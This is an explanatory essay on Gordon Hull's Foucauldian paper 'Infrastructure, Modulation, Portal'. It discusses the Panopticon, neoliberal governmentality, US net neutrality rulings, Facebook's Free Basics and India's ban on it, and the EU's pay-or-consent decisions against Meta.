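# Gordon Hull's "Infrastructure, Modulation, Portal": Foucault on how internet architecture shapes subjects

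## The paper and the ideas it takes from Foucault

Internet governance covers the laws, company policies and technical choices that determine how data moves across networks and what people can do online. In *Infrastructure, Modulation, Portal*, Hull (2022) argues that these laws, policies and technical choices also shape what kind of people internet users become. Gordon Hull is a professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte who works on philosophy, law and technology, especially privacy and intellectual property. Hull's university profile lists Michel Foucault (1926–1984), the French philosopher and historian of prisons and asylums, among his main theoretical influences.

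Hull posted the paper on SSRN, a repository for working papers, on 22 January 2021. The journal *Techné: Research in Philosophy and Technology* published the final version online on 27 April 2022 and in volume 26, issue 1, pages 84 to 114. This account is based on the abstract, which hardly changed between the two versions, and on Hull's other writings.

Hull sorts internet governance into three models. Infrastructure governance treats the internet as a common pool or public resource, like roads and bridges. Modulation governance treats governing the internet as shaping its traffic, and Hull studies it through the American debates on net neutrality, the rule that access providers treat lawful traffic alike. Portal governance treats the internet as a user experience built to make data mining easy, and Hull studies it through the data collection policies of the dominant platform companies.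 Hull classes modulation and portal governance as forms of "architectural disciplinary power" that undermine infrastructure governance. Hull argues that their rise serves mainly to remake parts of civil society by fostering market norms of consumption and entrepreneurialism, and therefore describes efforts to shape the internet's architecture as "techniques of subjectification". Most of Hull's vocabulary comes from Foucault, and some of it has a different meaning in ordinary English.

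### Discipline and the Panopticon

Disciplinary power is Foucault's term for power that trains people's conduct by arranging space, observing people and setting norms, more than by giving commands. Foucault (1995) introduces it in *Discipline & Punish*, a history of the prison first published in French in 1975, with a plague ordinance from the end of the seventeenth century. The town shuts its gates. An official called a syndic locks each family into its house from the outside, then returns every day to call the inhabitants by name to their windows. If someone fails to appear, the syndic must find out why. The syndics report to the magistrates. Every resident has a fixed place, a regular observer and a written record, but the system needs guards on every street and backs its rules with the threat of death.

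The Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in 1791, gets a similar result with far less force. A ring of cells surrounds a central tower. Each cell runs the full depth of the building and has one window facing the tower and another facing outwards, so daylight shows the occupant in silhouette. Side walls separate the inmates, which stops convicts from plotting together or, in a school built the same way, schoolboys from copying. Blinds, inner partitions and zigzag entrances hide the inspector in the tower, because even a slight noise or gleam of light would give him away.

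An inmate can therefore always see the tower but can never tell whether anyone is looking out of it. Bentham's rule was that power should be "visible and unverifiable". Since someone may notice a lapse at any moment, the safe course is to behave all the time, and inmates end up supervising themselves. Each becomes, as Foucault puts it, "the principle of his own subjection". The tower could then stand empty. It also hardly matters who sits there, and Bentham thought that the director's family, friends, visitors or servants would do. The arrangement of bodies, light and lines of sight controls the inmates.

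This is also the simplest case of subjectification, the process by which practices and institutions make people into subjects of a certain kind, who understand and conduct themselves accordingly. A locked door changes what a prisoner can do but may not change how he sees himself. The Panopticon is supposed to go further and make him someone who keeps watch on himself. Leach, in *Can a Building Be an Apparatus?*, describes speed cameras as a present-day Panopticon, since drivers slow down without knowing whether the camera is recording. But a driver who brakes for the camera and speeds up again afterwards has only responded to a risk. Hull's conclusion is about subjects, so evidence that a network design changes what users do will support it only in part.

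Nobody ever built Bentham's prison, the Panopticon, and Leach points out that Foucault called it a diagram, a mechanism of power reduced to its ideal form. It explains how a kind of power could work but doesn't record how inmates behaved. In the blog post *Lessons from Agre on Privacy as Capture (Part 2)*, Hull (2019) acknowledged Foucault's reliance on the Panopticon as an often-noticed limitation, which scholars inspired by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze had criticised for twenty years.

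### What a building can and cannot do

Hull's abstract begins from Foucault's "remarks on the importance of architecture to disciplinary power" without naming a text. The Panopticon chapter is the most likely source. Foucault is much more cautious in his fullest discussion of architecture as such, *Space Knowledge and Power* (Foucault, 1982), an interview with the anthropologist Paul Rabinow. He describes architecture there as an "element of support" that allocates people in space, channels their circulation and codes their relations with one another. Channelling circulation comes closest to what Hull means by modulation.

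Support is weaker than control. Foucault told Rabinow that "liberty is a practice" and that there are "no machines of freedom", meaning that no project can secure liberty by its design alone. His example was the Familistère at Guise, the housing that the manufacturer Jean-Baptiste Godin built for his workers from 1859. Godin meant it to serve their freedom, and Foucault accepted that it was a real sign and instrument of their autonomy. But everyone could see anyone who entered or left. The same layout could have served as a prison, and Foucault thought it might well have put the residents under "a rather unbearable group pressure". However, it would oppress them only if they were prepared to watch one another.

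This is hard to reconcile with *Discipline & Punish*, where Foucault wrote that the Panopticon produces "homogeneous effects of power" whatever use anyone makes of it. Leach reads the interview as qualifying the earlier claim without withdrawing it. On this reading, the building's use as a prison governs the inmates' behaviour, and the layout assists. Leach suggests that the same structure would work perfectly well as a club if the cells held dancers who invited the gaze from the centre. A pamphlet on Foucault from The Funambulist, which publishes on architecture and politics, objects that he underestimated the power that architecture has in itself. The objection has some merit, since a wall stops whoever walks into it and the prisoner did not choose how the building is used.

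If, as Foucault says in the interview, architecture supports practices but does not create them alone, then no network design can turn people into consumers by itself, and Hull's argument must also cover the contracts, prices and habits that surround the design. Still, architecture constrains people more on the internet than in Foucault's example of a house. He remarked that an architect has no power over him, since he could always put up partitions or add a chimney, but most people cannot rebuild the broadband connection or social network they use.

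Foucault also doubted that architects were the right people to study. From the nineteenth century on, he said, the people who "thought out space" were the engineers of roads, bridges and railways, because architects had no command of "territory, communication, and speed". His remarks on the railways are a warning against inferring social effects from a technical plan. Some in France expected railways to make war impossible by making peoples familiar with one another, while the German military command understood that railways would make war much easier to wage.

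### Governing through freedom

Discipline works on individuals in a particular place. Hull's thesis also concerns markets and civil society, so he also needs governmentality, Foucault's term for the ways of reasoning and the techniques that guide the conduct of people and populations. Foucault used "government" in a wide sense, and spoke to Rabinow of the government of children and souls as well as states.

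Foucault said in the interview that in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries "police" meant a whole programme for regulating conduct, with the well-run city as the model for the entire territory. Towards the end of the eighteenth century, he said, political thinkers concluded that a ruler who governs too much brings about the opposite of what he wants. They had discovered "society", a complex reality with its own laws and reactions, which no police could fully penetrate.

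Foucault (2008) continues this history in *The Birth of Biopolitics*, the English edition of lectures he gave in Paris in 1979. He argues that liberal government can operate only if certain freedoms exist, such as the freedom to buy and sell, so it must produce and organise them as well as leave people alone. A free market needs laws against monopoly, for instance, and a free labour market needs enough qualified workers. In the lecture of 24 January, Foucault said that economic freedom and disciplinary techniques are "completely bound up with each other". Bentham again provided the link, since late in life he proposed the Panopticon as the formula for liberal government as a whole, which should supervise and step in only when something departs from its normal course.

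In the lecture of 4 April, Foucault treated civil society as the "correlate" of the liberal art of government, the field that such government needs in order to have something to govern. This differs from the common use of the phrase for the churches, clubs and associations that stand apart from the state and hold it in check. Foucault saw economic man and civil society as inseparable parts of one technology. He drew on the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, for whom civil society joins individuals spontaneously, with no founding contract. The economic bond grows up within these ties but also tends to loosen them, because individuals pursue their own gain. Given this background, Hull's worry that market norms are remaking parts of civil society does not presuppose that civil society was free of power before the platforms arrived.

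Foucault describes the norms themselves in the lecture of 14 March, where he explains the work of the American economists Theodore Schultz and Gary Becker. They look at the wage from the worker's side, as an income. Irving Fisher, an earlier economist, had defined income as the return on a capital, and capital as anything that can yield future income. A wage must then be the return on the worker's own set of abilities. This "human capital" is inseparable from the person who has it. Like a machine, it has a working life in which it earns little at first, then more, then less as it ages. On this view, workers are small enterprises instead of sellers of labour at a market price. Economic man becomes "an entrepreneur of himself" rather than the partner in exchange of classical theory.

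Once economists see people this way, much of life counts as investment, including schooling, medical care and the hours a mother spends with a small child. A migrant also invests, by giving up wages during the move and bearing the strain of settling in a new place in the hope of better pay or status later. Becker extended the analysis to shopping, where the consumer uses the capital at his disposal to produce his own satisfaction. This helps explain why Hull pairs consumption with entrepreneurialism. In Becker's theory, the shopper and the founder of a firm both run an enterprise, so a single norm could cover them.

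In these lectures, Foucault was reporting how certain economists analyse behaviour. Their theory describes everyone as an enterprise, but this does not show that anyone has come to live as one. It is also not settled whether Foucault meant the report as criticism. Behrent (2009), in *Liberalism without Humanism*, argues that Foucault strategically endorsed neoliberalism in these years. If he is right, readers who use the lectures to criticise the market must provide their own argument against it.

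Hull's thesis faces a further difficulty in joining the entrepreneur to the Panopticon. In the lecture of 21 March, Foucault discussed the neoliberal analysis of crime, which treats the offender as one more economic agent. According to the summary of that lecture, one consequence of this analysis is to put "the disciplinary model out of play". The lecture of 24 January, by contrast, gives some support to Hull's claim that a disciplinary architecture can foster market conduct. Since Foucault's course supports both positions, the connection needs its own argument.

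### Foucault and the internet before Hull

Legal scholars had applied Foucault's ideas to the internet about 25 years earlier. The best-known example is James Boyle's article *Foucault in Cyberspace* (1997). Boyle, then a law professor at American University, credited Jack Balkin and Lawrence Lessig with notable earlier uses of Foucault in the same area. He later gave a lecture with the same title at a Yale symposium (Boyle, 2000).

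Boyle argued against the belief that states could not regulate the internet. Its defenders summed up their reasons in three slogans: the network "interprets censorship as damage and routes around it"; the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, is only a local ordinance in cyberspace; and "information wants to be free". Boyle had some sympathy with all three, but he argued that they relied on a mistaken picture of law, in which a sovereign issues commands, backed by threats, to the population of a fixed territory. Law of that sort does look helpless against a global network. But Foucault had described another kind of power, which works through constant surveillance and material constraint, and a state can use it by building its rules into the technology.

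Boyle's first example was the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which Congress passed to keep indecent material from minors and the Supreme Court struck down in 1997. Libertarians thought the ruling proved them right, but Boyle looked at what had developed around the statute. The act offered immunity to publishers who used any feasible technical method to keep minors out. Meanwhile, software engineers who disliked the law had set out to show that it was unnecessary. They devised the Platform for Internet Content Selection, a system of rating labels in the code of web pages that filtering software could read. Its supporters called it neutral because anyone could rate pages by any standard, such as a religious or feminist one. Boyle suspected that in practice it would favor some values and shut out others. A privately run means of censorship was spreading with much less notice than the failed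 criminal penalty had received.

This anticipates much of Hull's approach, including the attention to technical design and to private companies as well as the state. But Boyle described his own use of Foucault as "opportunistic and unsystematic", and his account stops short of Hull's main claim. He focused on how hardwired rules restrict what people can say and read. In a footnote he acknowledged that there were "interesting things to be said about the construction of subjectivity in cyberspace", but left them to others.

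## Infrastructure and modulation: the internet as a public resource and as managed traffic

### Why roads stay open to everyone

In Hull's first model, the internet is like roads and bridges. Brett Frischmann, a professor of law, business and economics at Villanova University, worked out the economics behind that comparison, most fully in the 2012 book *Infrastructure*. Frischmann counts a resource as infrastructure if it meets three conditions: many people can use it at once, at least until it gets crowded; they want it mainly as a means to something else; and it serves a wide range of activities, including some that nobody sells.

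The textbook argument for cheap access can be illustrated with a bridge that a town has already built. One more car on a quiet morning costs almost nothing, so a $3 toll that keeps away a driver who values the trip at $2 wastes $2. Frischmann adds that a trip is often worth more in total than it is to the driver. A volunteer who crosses to teach an evening class will pay only what the trip is worth to her, but her students also benefit, and their employers and children may too. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers, and the bridge's owner cannot charge for them.

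An owner who could set a different price for each kind of trip would therefore favour the freight company, which can recover the toll from its customers, over the volunteer. Nobody can list the valuable trips in advance either. Frischmann proposes opening the resource to everyone on the same terms, whoever they are and whatever they are doing. Open access allows a toll that varies with the weight of the vehicle or the time of day, but not one that depends on whether the driver is going to work or to a political rally.

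The network that carries internet traffic can work in the same way. Computers cut each message into packets, each carrying its destination address. The media scholar Lori Emerson describes the two main protocols in *The Net Has Never Been Neutral*. The Internet Protocol addresses the packets and relays them in no particular order, while the Transmission Control Protocol puts them back in order and handles errors. A router needs only the address to forward a packet, so it can treat part of a film and part of a school essay alike. Someone who invents a new use for the network therefore does not need the owner's permission.

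Hull also calls the internet a "common pool". Economists usually reserve that term for resources such as fisheries, where it is hard to keep people out and each person's catch leaves less for the rest. One person's use of an internet connection leaves less for others only when the connection is busy, and most of the argument over traffic shaping concerns those busy hours.

### How a provider shapes traffic

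Hull uses "modulation" to mean traffic shaping, a narrower sense than Deleuze's. To shape traffic, an access provider must tell one stream from another. The address on a packet often reveals which service it comes from, and other header fields can indicate the type of application. Some equipment also reads past the header. Encryption hides the contents, but the size and timing of the packets may still distinguish a video call from a download. Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger, who call "traffic management" a euphemism for surveillance and control, write in *Why the FCC should prevent ISPs from micromanaging our lives* that access providers spent two decades building up this ability to monitor data streams.

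Once the provider has identified a stream, it can block it by discarding the packets, slow it by limiting it to a fixed rate, or prioritise it by sending its packets first whenever the line is full. It can also leave the speed unchanged and exempt certain applications from the customer's data allowance, a practice called "zero rating". CIMA, a centre that studies support for independent media, describes many of these deals as partnerships between a mobile operator and a social media platform, and worries that they concentrate market power and narrow the range of media people see. Zero rating is harder to condemn than blocking because customers get something free, and Shepherd (2019), in *Net neutrality regulation and the participatory condition*, notes that it sets consumers' interests against one another.

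Suppose 25 households share a line that carries 100 megabits per second (Mbps), and each wants to watch a stream that needs 5 Mbps, for a total of 125 Mbps. If the provider treats the streams alike, each gets 4 Mbps. If the services behind ten of the streams pay for priority, those ten get the full 5 Mbps each, and the other fifteen share the remaining 50 Mbps, at about 3.3 Mbps each. Priority adds no capacity, so the 10 Mbps gained by the ten streams comes from the other fifteen.

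The provider now also earns money from the shortage. If it upgraded the line to 125 Mbps, every stream would get what it needs and no service would have a reason to pay for priority. Providers may still upgrade, since customers could leave for a faster rival, but many households have few rivals to choose from.

### The American rules

For two decades the American dispute over net neutrality, Hull's case study, has depended on how the Communications Act classifies broadband. As the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) explains, a "telecommunications service" under the act transmits information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content, while an "information service" offers a capability for storing, processing or retrieving information, among other things. Only the first makes its provider a common carrier, a business that, like a railway, must serve the public without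 unfair discrimination.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates American communications, first tried to enforce neutrality without classifying broadband providers as common carriers. In 2008 it ruled against the cable company Comcast for secretly degrading peer-to-peer applications, which let users exchange files directly. A federal appeals court threw out that ruling in 2010. The FCC adopted general rules the same year, but in 2014 the court struck down the main rules because the agency could impose such duties only on common carriers. In 2015 the FCC therefore reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and banned blocking, slowing and paid priority.

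Under President Trump's first administration, the FCC voted in 2017 to repeal the 2015 rules. Under President Biden, it restored them in 2024. The appeals court had upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal, because judges at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, read the statute for itself and set the restored rules aside. The judges rejected the FCC's view that providers run a "dumb pipe" and held that providers offer customers the capability to acquire, store and use data. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concludes that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts. The judges ruled on what the act allows and did not decide whether traffic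 shaping is harmful.

States can still have their own neutrality rules, but the federal government is now using money to stop them. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California, which has the country's strongest neutrality laws, has agreed to take $1.4 billion to bring broadband to 270,000 people. The money comes from a programme that Congress created in 2021, and since November 2025 its terms have required states to stop enforcing neutrality rules and any rules that affect the price of broadband. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) says the ban on enforcement lasts 14 years. California accepted the money in early November 2026 but is challenging the conditions, and it still wants to enforce its neutrality rules, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*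 (Neenan, 2026).

The California case also shows that public funding is not enough to make a network infrastructure in the sense of Hull's first model, which requires the network to be open to all uses on equal terms. The federal government is paying for cables, much as it might pay for a highway, while trying to remove the rule that keeps them open.

### How modulation undermines infrastructure

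Hull's abstract does not explain how modulation governance undermines infrastructure governance, but Frischmann's economics offers a plausible explanation. A provider that cannot distinguish between uses has to sell the same access for all of them, including those with large spillovers. Once it can distinguish them, it has a reason to favour those that bring in money, and the same cables no longer serve all uses equally. A commercial streaming service can pay for priority, while a volunteer-run archive probably can't, even if the public gains more from the archive.

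Some kinds of traffic priority harm infrastructure governance more than others. Roads remain a public resource even though they have bus lanes and ambulances get priority. Similarly, a rule that put emergency calls first would do little harm, because it would be public and would apply to every caller. Selling priority to the highest bidder would do much more.

It is less obvious why Hull counts traffic shaping as a form of disciplinary power. Providers watch their customers' traffic, and Foucault described architecture as channelling circulation. But the inmates of the Panopticon behaved because they knew someone might be watching. A customer whose provider has slowed a video may think the site is bad and go elsewhere, without learning to supervise himself.

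### Active and passive users

Frischmann and Selinger come closer to Hull's concern with subjects, arguing that neutrality lets people be "active and productive human beings rather than passive consumers". In their view, the dispute is about who decides what you do online, whom you deal with and how you live. They criticise their own allies for defending neutrality as a protection for large content companies such as Netflix, because this divides the internet into companies that supply content and customers who receive it. They point out that everyone online exchanges data and that anyone might start "the next Google or Wikipedia". The Sixth Circuit's opinion draws the division they object to, describing broadband as connecting "end users", whom it identifies as consumers, to "edge providers" such as Netflix, Amazon and Facebook.

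The mechanism is believable. If a provider favours a few large video services, watching them becomes easier and running a small site becomes harder. But Frischmann and Selinger do not compare how people behave on neutral and managed networks. The federal rules were in force for only about three years before the repeal, and they can explain the internet's earlier openness by providers' lack of the technical means to control it. The years since the repeal would be a better test, though the effect of traffic shaping would be hard to separate from that of social media and smartphones, which may do far more to make people passive.

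Neutrality also probably falls within the market norms that Hull criticises. Newman (2016), in *The Debate Nobody Knows*, traces the idea to the defeat of an earlier campaign for "open access". In the late 1990s, when AT&T was buying cable companies, local regulators led by those in Portland, Oregon, tried to make it open its cables to rival internet providers. Some campaigners hoped this would save local free networks and non-profit groups. By 2002 the FCC had blocked this approach. The law professor Tim Wu then proposed network neutrality in 2003, and defended it as a way of "preserving a Darwinian competition among every conceivable use of the Internet". Newman concludes that the campaign for neutrality helped to build neoliberalism even as its supporters fought the cable companies.

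If Newman is right, Hull cannot treat the defence of network neutrality as simply a defence against the market. But people's reasons for supporting a rule don't determine its effects. A neutral network carries the non-profit Wikipedia and the for-profit Google on the same terms. Frischmann's argument from spillovers also supports neutrality without relying on competition.

Shepherd questions the ideal of the active user itself. She argues that taking part online has become a norm, which powerful institutions can use for their own ends. Her evidence comes from the FCC's public consultations. The FCC received nearly four million comments in 2014, and campaigners celebrated the rules that followed as a victory for the public. In 2017 it received about 22 million, over half of them with false or misleading personal details, and repealed the rules. Despite all this activity, the public had little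 control over the result.

### Does a network need managing?

Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the internet's original design deserves special protection. In *Modularity Theory and Internet Regulation*, Yoo (2016) starts from the engineering principle that no architecture does everything well. A general-purpose network can carry almost anything, but it costs more than one built for a particular job, and its generality can obstruct some kinds of innovation. Yoo complains that regulators have no theory for telling a natural change in the network from an anticompetitive one, so they tend to defend the existing architecture.

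Emerson's history gives an example of this trade-off, citing the engineers Fred Goldstein and John Day, who point out that the designers of the Internet Protocol did not optimise it for voice or video. Suppose the ten favoured streams in the invented case above were video calls, which break up below 5 Mbps, and the other fifteen were file downloads. Each download would take a fifth longer, which most people would probably accept.

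Supporters of neutrality have a good reply: their rule never banned all management. Wu's proposal left operators "general freedom to manage bandwidth consumption". Frischmann and Selinger accept congestion pricing, which depends on when and how much people send, not on who they are or what they are doing. If a higher price at peak times persuaded five of the twenty-five households to wait, the other twenty would get their full 5 Mbps. However, peak prices fall hardest on the poor, and they give an urgent call no priority over a download. Yoo's point therefore has some force against a rule that forbids all sorting by type of traffic, but it is a much weaker defence of paid priority, which sorts by ability to pay.

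### Was the internet ever neutral?

Emerson herself objects to the belief that there was once a free and neutral internet to return to. She argues that the protocols were adopted largely because DARPA, the American defence research agency, had a bigger budget than its rivals and had already spent heavily on converting its machines. A small group of engineers, industry representatives and telephone authorities fought over the design. They could have combined the method they chose, which spreads control across the network, with the more centralised one that the telephone authorities preferred. Emerson calls the result a "closed open platform" because any network can join it but few people understand how it works or can change it.

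She nevertheless calls continued net neutrality "imperative", and the two positions are consistent. Somebody chose to build a motorway, and it favours drivers over train passengers, but it still matters whether the owner may turn cars away based on their destination.

The objection weakens the contrast between Hull's models more. Governments and companies can exercise power through the network without shaping traffic. In *Governance by Infrastructure*, DeNardis and Musiani (2016) describe the increasing use of domain names, addresses and protocols for law enforcement, surveillance and censorship. A state that removes a site's domain name can make the site very hard to find even if every provider forwards packets impartially. Hull presents all three models as expressions of power relations but does not class infrastructure governance as disciplinary. That distinction is easier to defend if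 infrastructure governance means a set of rules about who may use the network and for what, since the same cables and protocols can serve any of the three models.

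## Portals: how platforms collect data and what they make of their users

The net neutrality debate is about the companies that own the cables. Dean (2025), in *Toll Roads and Gated Communities*, complains that the debate distracts from companies such as Google and Facebook, which also control traffic by curating what people find online. Hull's third model, portal governance, covers these companies. Such a company wants people to enter through its own service and do things there that it can record.

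### How a portal works

Facebook's Free Basics is a good example because it combined a portal with free mobile data. Facebook started the programme in 2015, at first under the name Internet.org. Customers of partner mobile operators could open a limited set of websites without paying for data. According to *Inside the Walled Garden* (Sen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2017), the programme had spread to more than 60 countries within two years.

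Facebook's first step was to become the place where people enter the internet. Anyone who wanted a site on Free Basics had to redesign it to meet Facebook's technical requirements and then apply for approval. Users reached the approved sites through an app or a single web page. Global Voices' *Facebook's Free Basics Doesn't Connect You to the Global Internet* (2017) found Facebook at the top of the main screen. Each version tested typically offered another 120 to 150 services, but most were in a drop-down menu that newcomers could easily miss. Users could still reach the rest of the internet if they could pay for data.

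The portal also recorded people's ordinary browsing. All the traffic went through Facebook's proxies, computers that fetch pages on the user's behalf, which let operators recognise the free traffic and not charge for it. Facebook could also see which sites people visited, when and for how long, even if they never logged in to Facebook. The companies behind the sites could learn from these visits too. One was BabyCenter, a source of health information owned by Johnson & Johnson. A manager there told a trade magazine in 2014 that the company could tell from a mother's searches what she would do before she did it.

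Companies then combine such records into profiles, which can reveal far more than users meant to disclose. Hull (2015), in *Successful failure*, cites the retailer Canadian Tire, which found that cardholders who bought felt pads to protect their floors were good credit risks. He also cites Kosinski and colleagues (2013), who used people's Facebook "likes" to tell Democrats from Republicans with 85% accuracy. They found that people who liked Hello Kitty tended to score low on emotional stability. Even the company may not know of such a link until someone runs the analysis.

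Finally, the profile affects what the user sees next. Monica Bonilla, who tested Free Basics in Colombia for Global Voices, noticed that her Facebook feed had changed to reflect what she had browsed elsewhere in the app. This is one person's observation, but it illustrates a loop in which browsing produces data, the data changes what Facebook offers the user, and the user's response produces more data.

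The free version was also slow. In tests in Pakistan, Sen and colleagues found a median speed of 80 kilobits per second for free pages, against 320 for the paid versions of the same sites. They later put two sites of their own on Free Basics and measured connections from Pakistan and South Africa. The service was slow partly because Facebook's own proxies limited speeds to 150 kilobits per second. A later Facebook service, Discover, gave access to any website in a stripped-down form, but it stripped some sites more than others. Rest of World's *How Facebook Discover replicated many of Free Basics' mistakes* reports that it removed 4% of the images on Instagram, which Facebook owns, more than 65% on some other popular sites, and nothing from Facebook's own site. By treating sites differently, Facebook was shaping traffic as well as running a portal, so a single product can fit both of Hull's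 models.

Fewer Free Basics users were new to the internet than its publicity suggested. Engadget's *Case study finds the drawbacks of Facebook's 'free' internet* cites a survey of 8,000 users by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, in which only 12% had never been online before. About a third used it to supplement a regular data plan or public Wi-Fi, and a portal has less power over people who have other ways to get online.

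### India's ban

Facebook brought the service to India in early 2015 with the operator Reliance Communications. *Internet governance as 'ideology in practice'* (Gurumurthy and Chami, 2016) describes the fight that followed. By April, the Save the Internet campaign had generated over a million emails to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) supporting net neutrality. In May, according to Techdirt's *Facebook's Plan To Be The Compuserve Of Developing Nations* (2015), 67 activist groups from 31 countries wrote an open letter arguing that the service would hurt the poor by keeping them from much of the internet. Facebook replied with a large advertising campaign, and in December it sent its Indian users notifications asking them to support Free Basics. Users could send TRAI a ready-written message with one click, and TRAI received 1.35 million of these messages. The regulator complained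 that Facebook had turned a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated poll".

On 8 February 2016 TRAI issued the *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*. The regulations forbid operators from charging different prices for data depending on its content. They do not mention Free Basics, but they made it unlawful in the form Facebook offered. Operators may still cut prices for emergency services, and they may give away a limited amount of data if customers can use it anywhere on the internet.

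Part of TRAI's reasoning comes close to Hull's. Most Indians were not yet online, and TRAI warned that newcomers' "knowledge and outlook" would depend on what companies selected for them. Facebook expected people who could not afford data to move on to the full internet, but TRAI doubted they ever would. TRAI offered no measurements of users to support its prediction about their outlook.

The ban covered prices but not the portal itself, so Facebook could still collect data from Indians who paid for their own connections. In May 2016 TRAI even opened a consultation on letting internet companies give users free mobile data, provided that telecom operators did not act as gatekeepers. Gurumurthy and Chami object that this approach ignored how monopoly platforms limit users' choices.

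### From design to subjects

Regulators can ban a tariff without settling whether portals change people. Hull's abstract says that they do but does not set out the steps. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. The architecture of a network makes some conduct easy and other conduct hard.
2. Modulation and portal governance favour buying, self-promotion and trading personal data for services.
3. When people repeat a kind of conduct often enough, they come to see it as normal and to judge themselves by it.
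4. Therefore, shaping the architecture in these ways is a technique of subjectification, which makes people into consumers and entrepreneurs of themselves.

The first premise is the safest. In the 2015 paper, Hull points out that most people never change a default setting, partly because changing it takes effort and partly because they take the default as a sign of what a reasonable user would want. For self-promotion, he cites a study of Canadian students by Christofides and colleagues (2009), who found that disclosure on Facebook correlated with popularity. The third premise needs the most support, and Hull spends most of the 2015 paper defending it.

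### The successful failure of consent

The paper is about privacy self-management, the legal model in which users make their own privacy choices through notice and consent. Hull first argues that this model fails by its defenders' own economic standards. Users can't judge whether to trade their data for a service when neither they nor the company knows what later analysis will reveal. They also lack the time to read privacy policies. McDonald and Cranor (2008) calculated that reading the policy of every site one visits, once, would take about 244 hours a year. Even people who know what they want to share often fail to set their privacy controls to match. Madejski and colleagues (2011) checked the Facebook settings of students at Columbia University and found that 93.8% had revealed something they wanted to hide, while 84.6% had hidden something they wanted to share. People who refuse to join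 also lose out if their friends arrange their lives on the site.

Privacy self-management would still be flawed if people understood every choice, because one person's disclosure affects others. Hull takes an example from the law professor Scott Peppet, in which an insurer offers a discount to drivers who let it track them. The best drivers accept because the data will show that they drive well. Anyone who still refuses then looks worse than average, so the next-best drivers accept too. Each driver chooses freely, but each acceptance makes the remaining refusals look more suspicious, until even bad drivers sign up to avoid seeming to have something terrible to hide.

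Hull argues that the consent model remains standard, despite working so badly, because it succeeds at changing how users think about privacy. On every consent screen, users choose between more privacy and less, in a setting that encourages them to choose less. After enough repetitions, they come to think that normal people want less privacy. They also learn to regard privacy as a personal possession that they can exchange for services, and to blame themselves if the exchange goes badly.

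Privacy also matters to civil society, because some of its value belongs to groups. Hull's clearest example is the Supreme Court ruling that stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists. No single member could have worked out what that protection was worth, because each depended on all the others' names being withheld too. A platform that asks each person separately for access to her contacts does not account for this shared interest. Hull argues that friendship also changes when people conduct it on a site that rewards disclosure and sells access to its users.

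The 2015 paper also helps connect the Panopticon to the entrepreneur, a link that Foucault's lectures left uncertain. Hull describes an anxious Facebook user who constantly monitors her own behaviour online to avoid losing her job. Like Bentham's inmate, she watches herself because others may be looking, but her self-discipline is also enterprise, because she does it to protect her value on the labour market.

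### Paying for privacy in Europe

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has since put an explicit price on the bargain that Hull describes. In November 2023 it told its EU users to either consent to personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription for a version without ads. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, requires these platforms to offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to people who refuse to have their data combined between services. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports that the Commission found that "pay or consent" offered no such alternative and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025.

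By then Meta had changed the offer by adding a free option with less personalised ads in November 2024. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, objected in its *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026) that the new option came late in the sequence of screens, in unclear and slanted language, and that users got the impression they could ignore the later steps. The fine did not cover this version. However, Barczentewicz notes in *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?* that the Commission said Meta might still be breaking the law. The analysis criticises the Commission for disregarding the cost to the companies.

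The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the Commission warned Meta in June 2025 of possible daily fines. In December, Meta committed to offering users a new choice from January 2026 between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged this commitment but did not rule that the new screens comply.

Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that in July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the design of Facebook and Instagram breaches another law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission says some of the sites' features encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists these features as infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations.

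Users may get better terms from the dispute over pay or consent, but each would still have to decide alone how much data to give up, which is a form of privacy self-management. A rule against addictive design differs in a way that matters for Hull's argument, because it would apply whatever users had agreed to.

### Does the design change people?

Much of Hull's evidence shows what people do on a badly designed site, and some of it counts against his conclusion. The Columbia students who had revealed too much still wanted to hide something. Hull also reports that students thought it wrong to use a friend's posted location to turn up uninvited. These students have firm ideas about privacy that have little to do with prices. Evidence that self-management frustrates people's wishes makes it harder to argue that self-management has remade those wishes.

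A Foucauldian can answer that subjectification is rarely complete and concerns what people hold themselves responsible for as well as what they want. Someone may hate what Facebook does with her data and still believe that it is her job to find the right setting. Hull notes that users work hard to protect themselves from one another but seem to have given up on protecting themselves from the company. That fits his theory, but it also fits simple resignation, which requires no change in how people see themselves.

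Better evidence would come from following the same people over time. Free Basics reached different countries in different years, so researchers could have compared people who first went online through it with similar people who started on ordinary data plans. They could have asked both groups, before and after they went online, whether privacy is something a person may sell, who is to blame for a leak, and whether the state should limit data collection. A lasting difference between the groups' answers would support Hull, especially if it extended to matters outside the app, such as whether an employer may monitor staff.

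### Law and market ideas as the cause

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti has written a genealogy, or critical history, of platform regulation that gives legal and market ideas a central place. Her account suggests a rival explanation, that platforms look as they do because lawmakers already thought of people as consumers making bargains. Hull's own case is open to this objection. Notice and consent is primarily a legal device, and companies build consent screens because a click has legal effect. In India, a change in the law ended Free Basics, though the phones and masts stayed the same.

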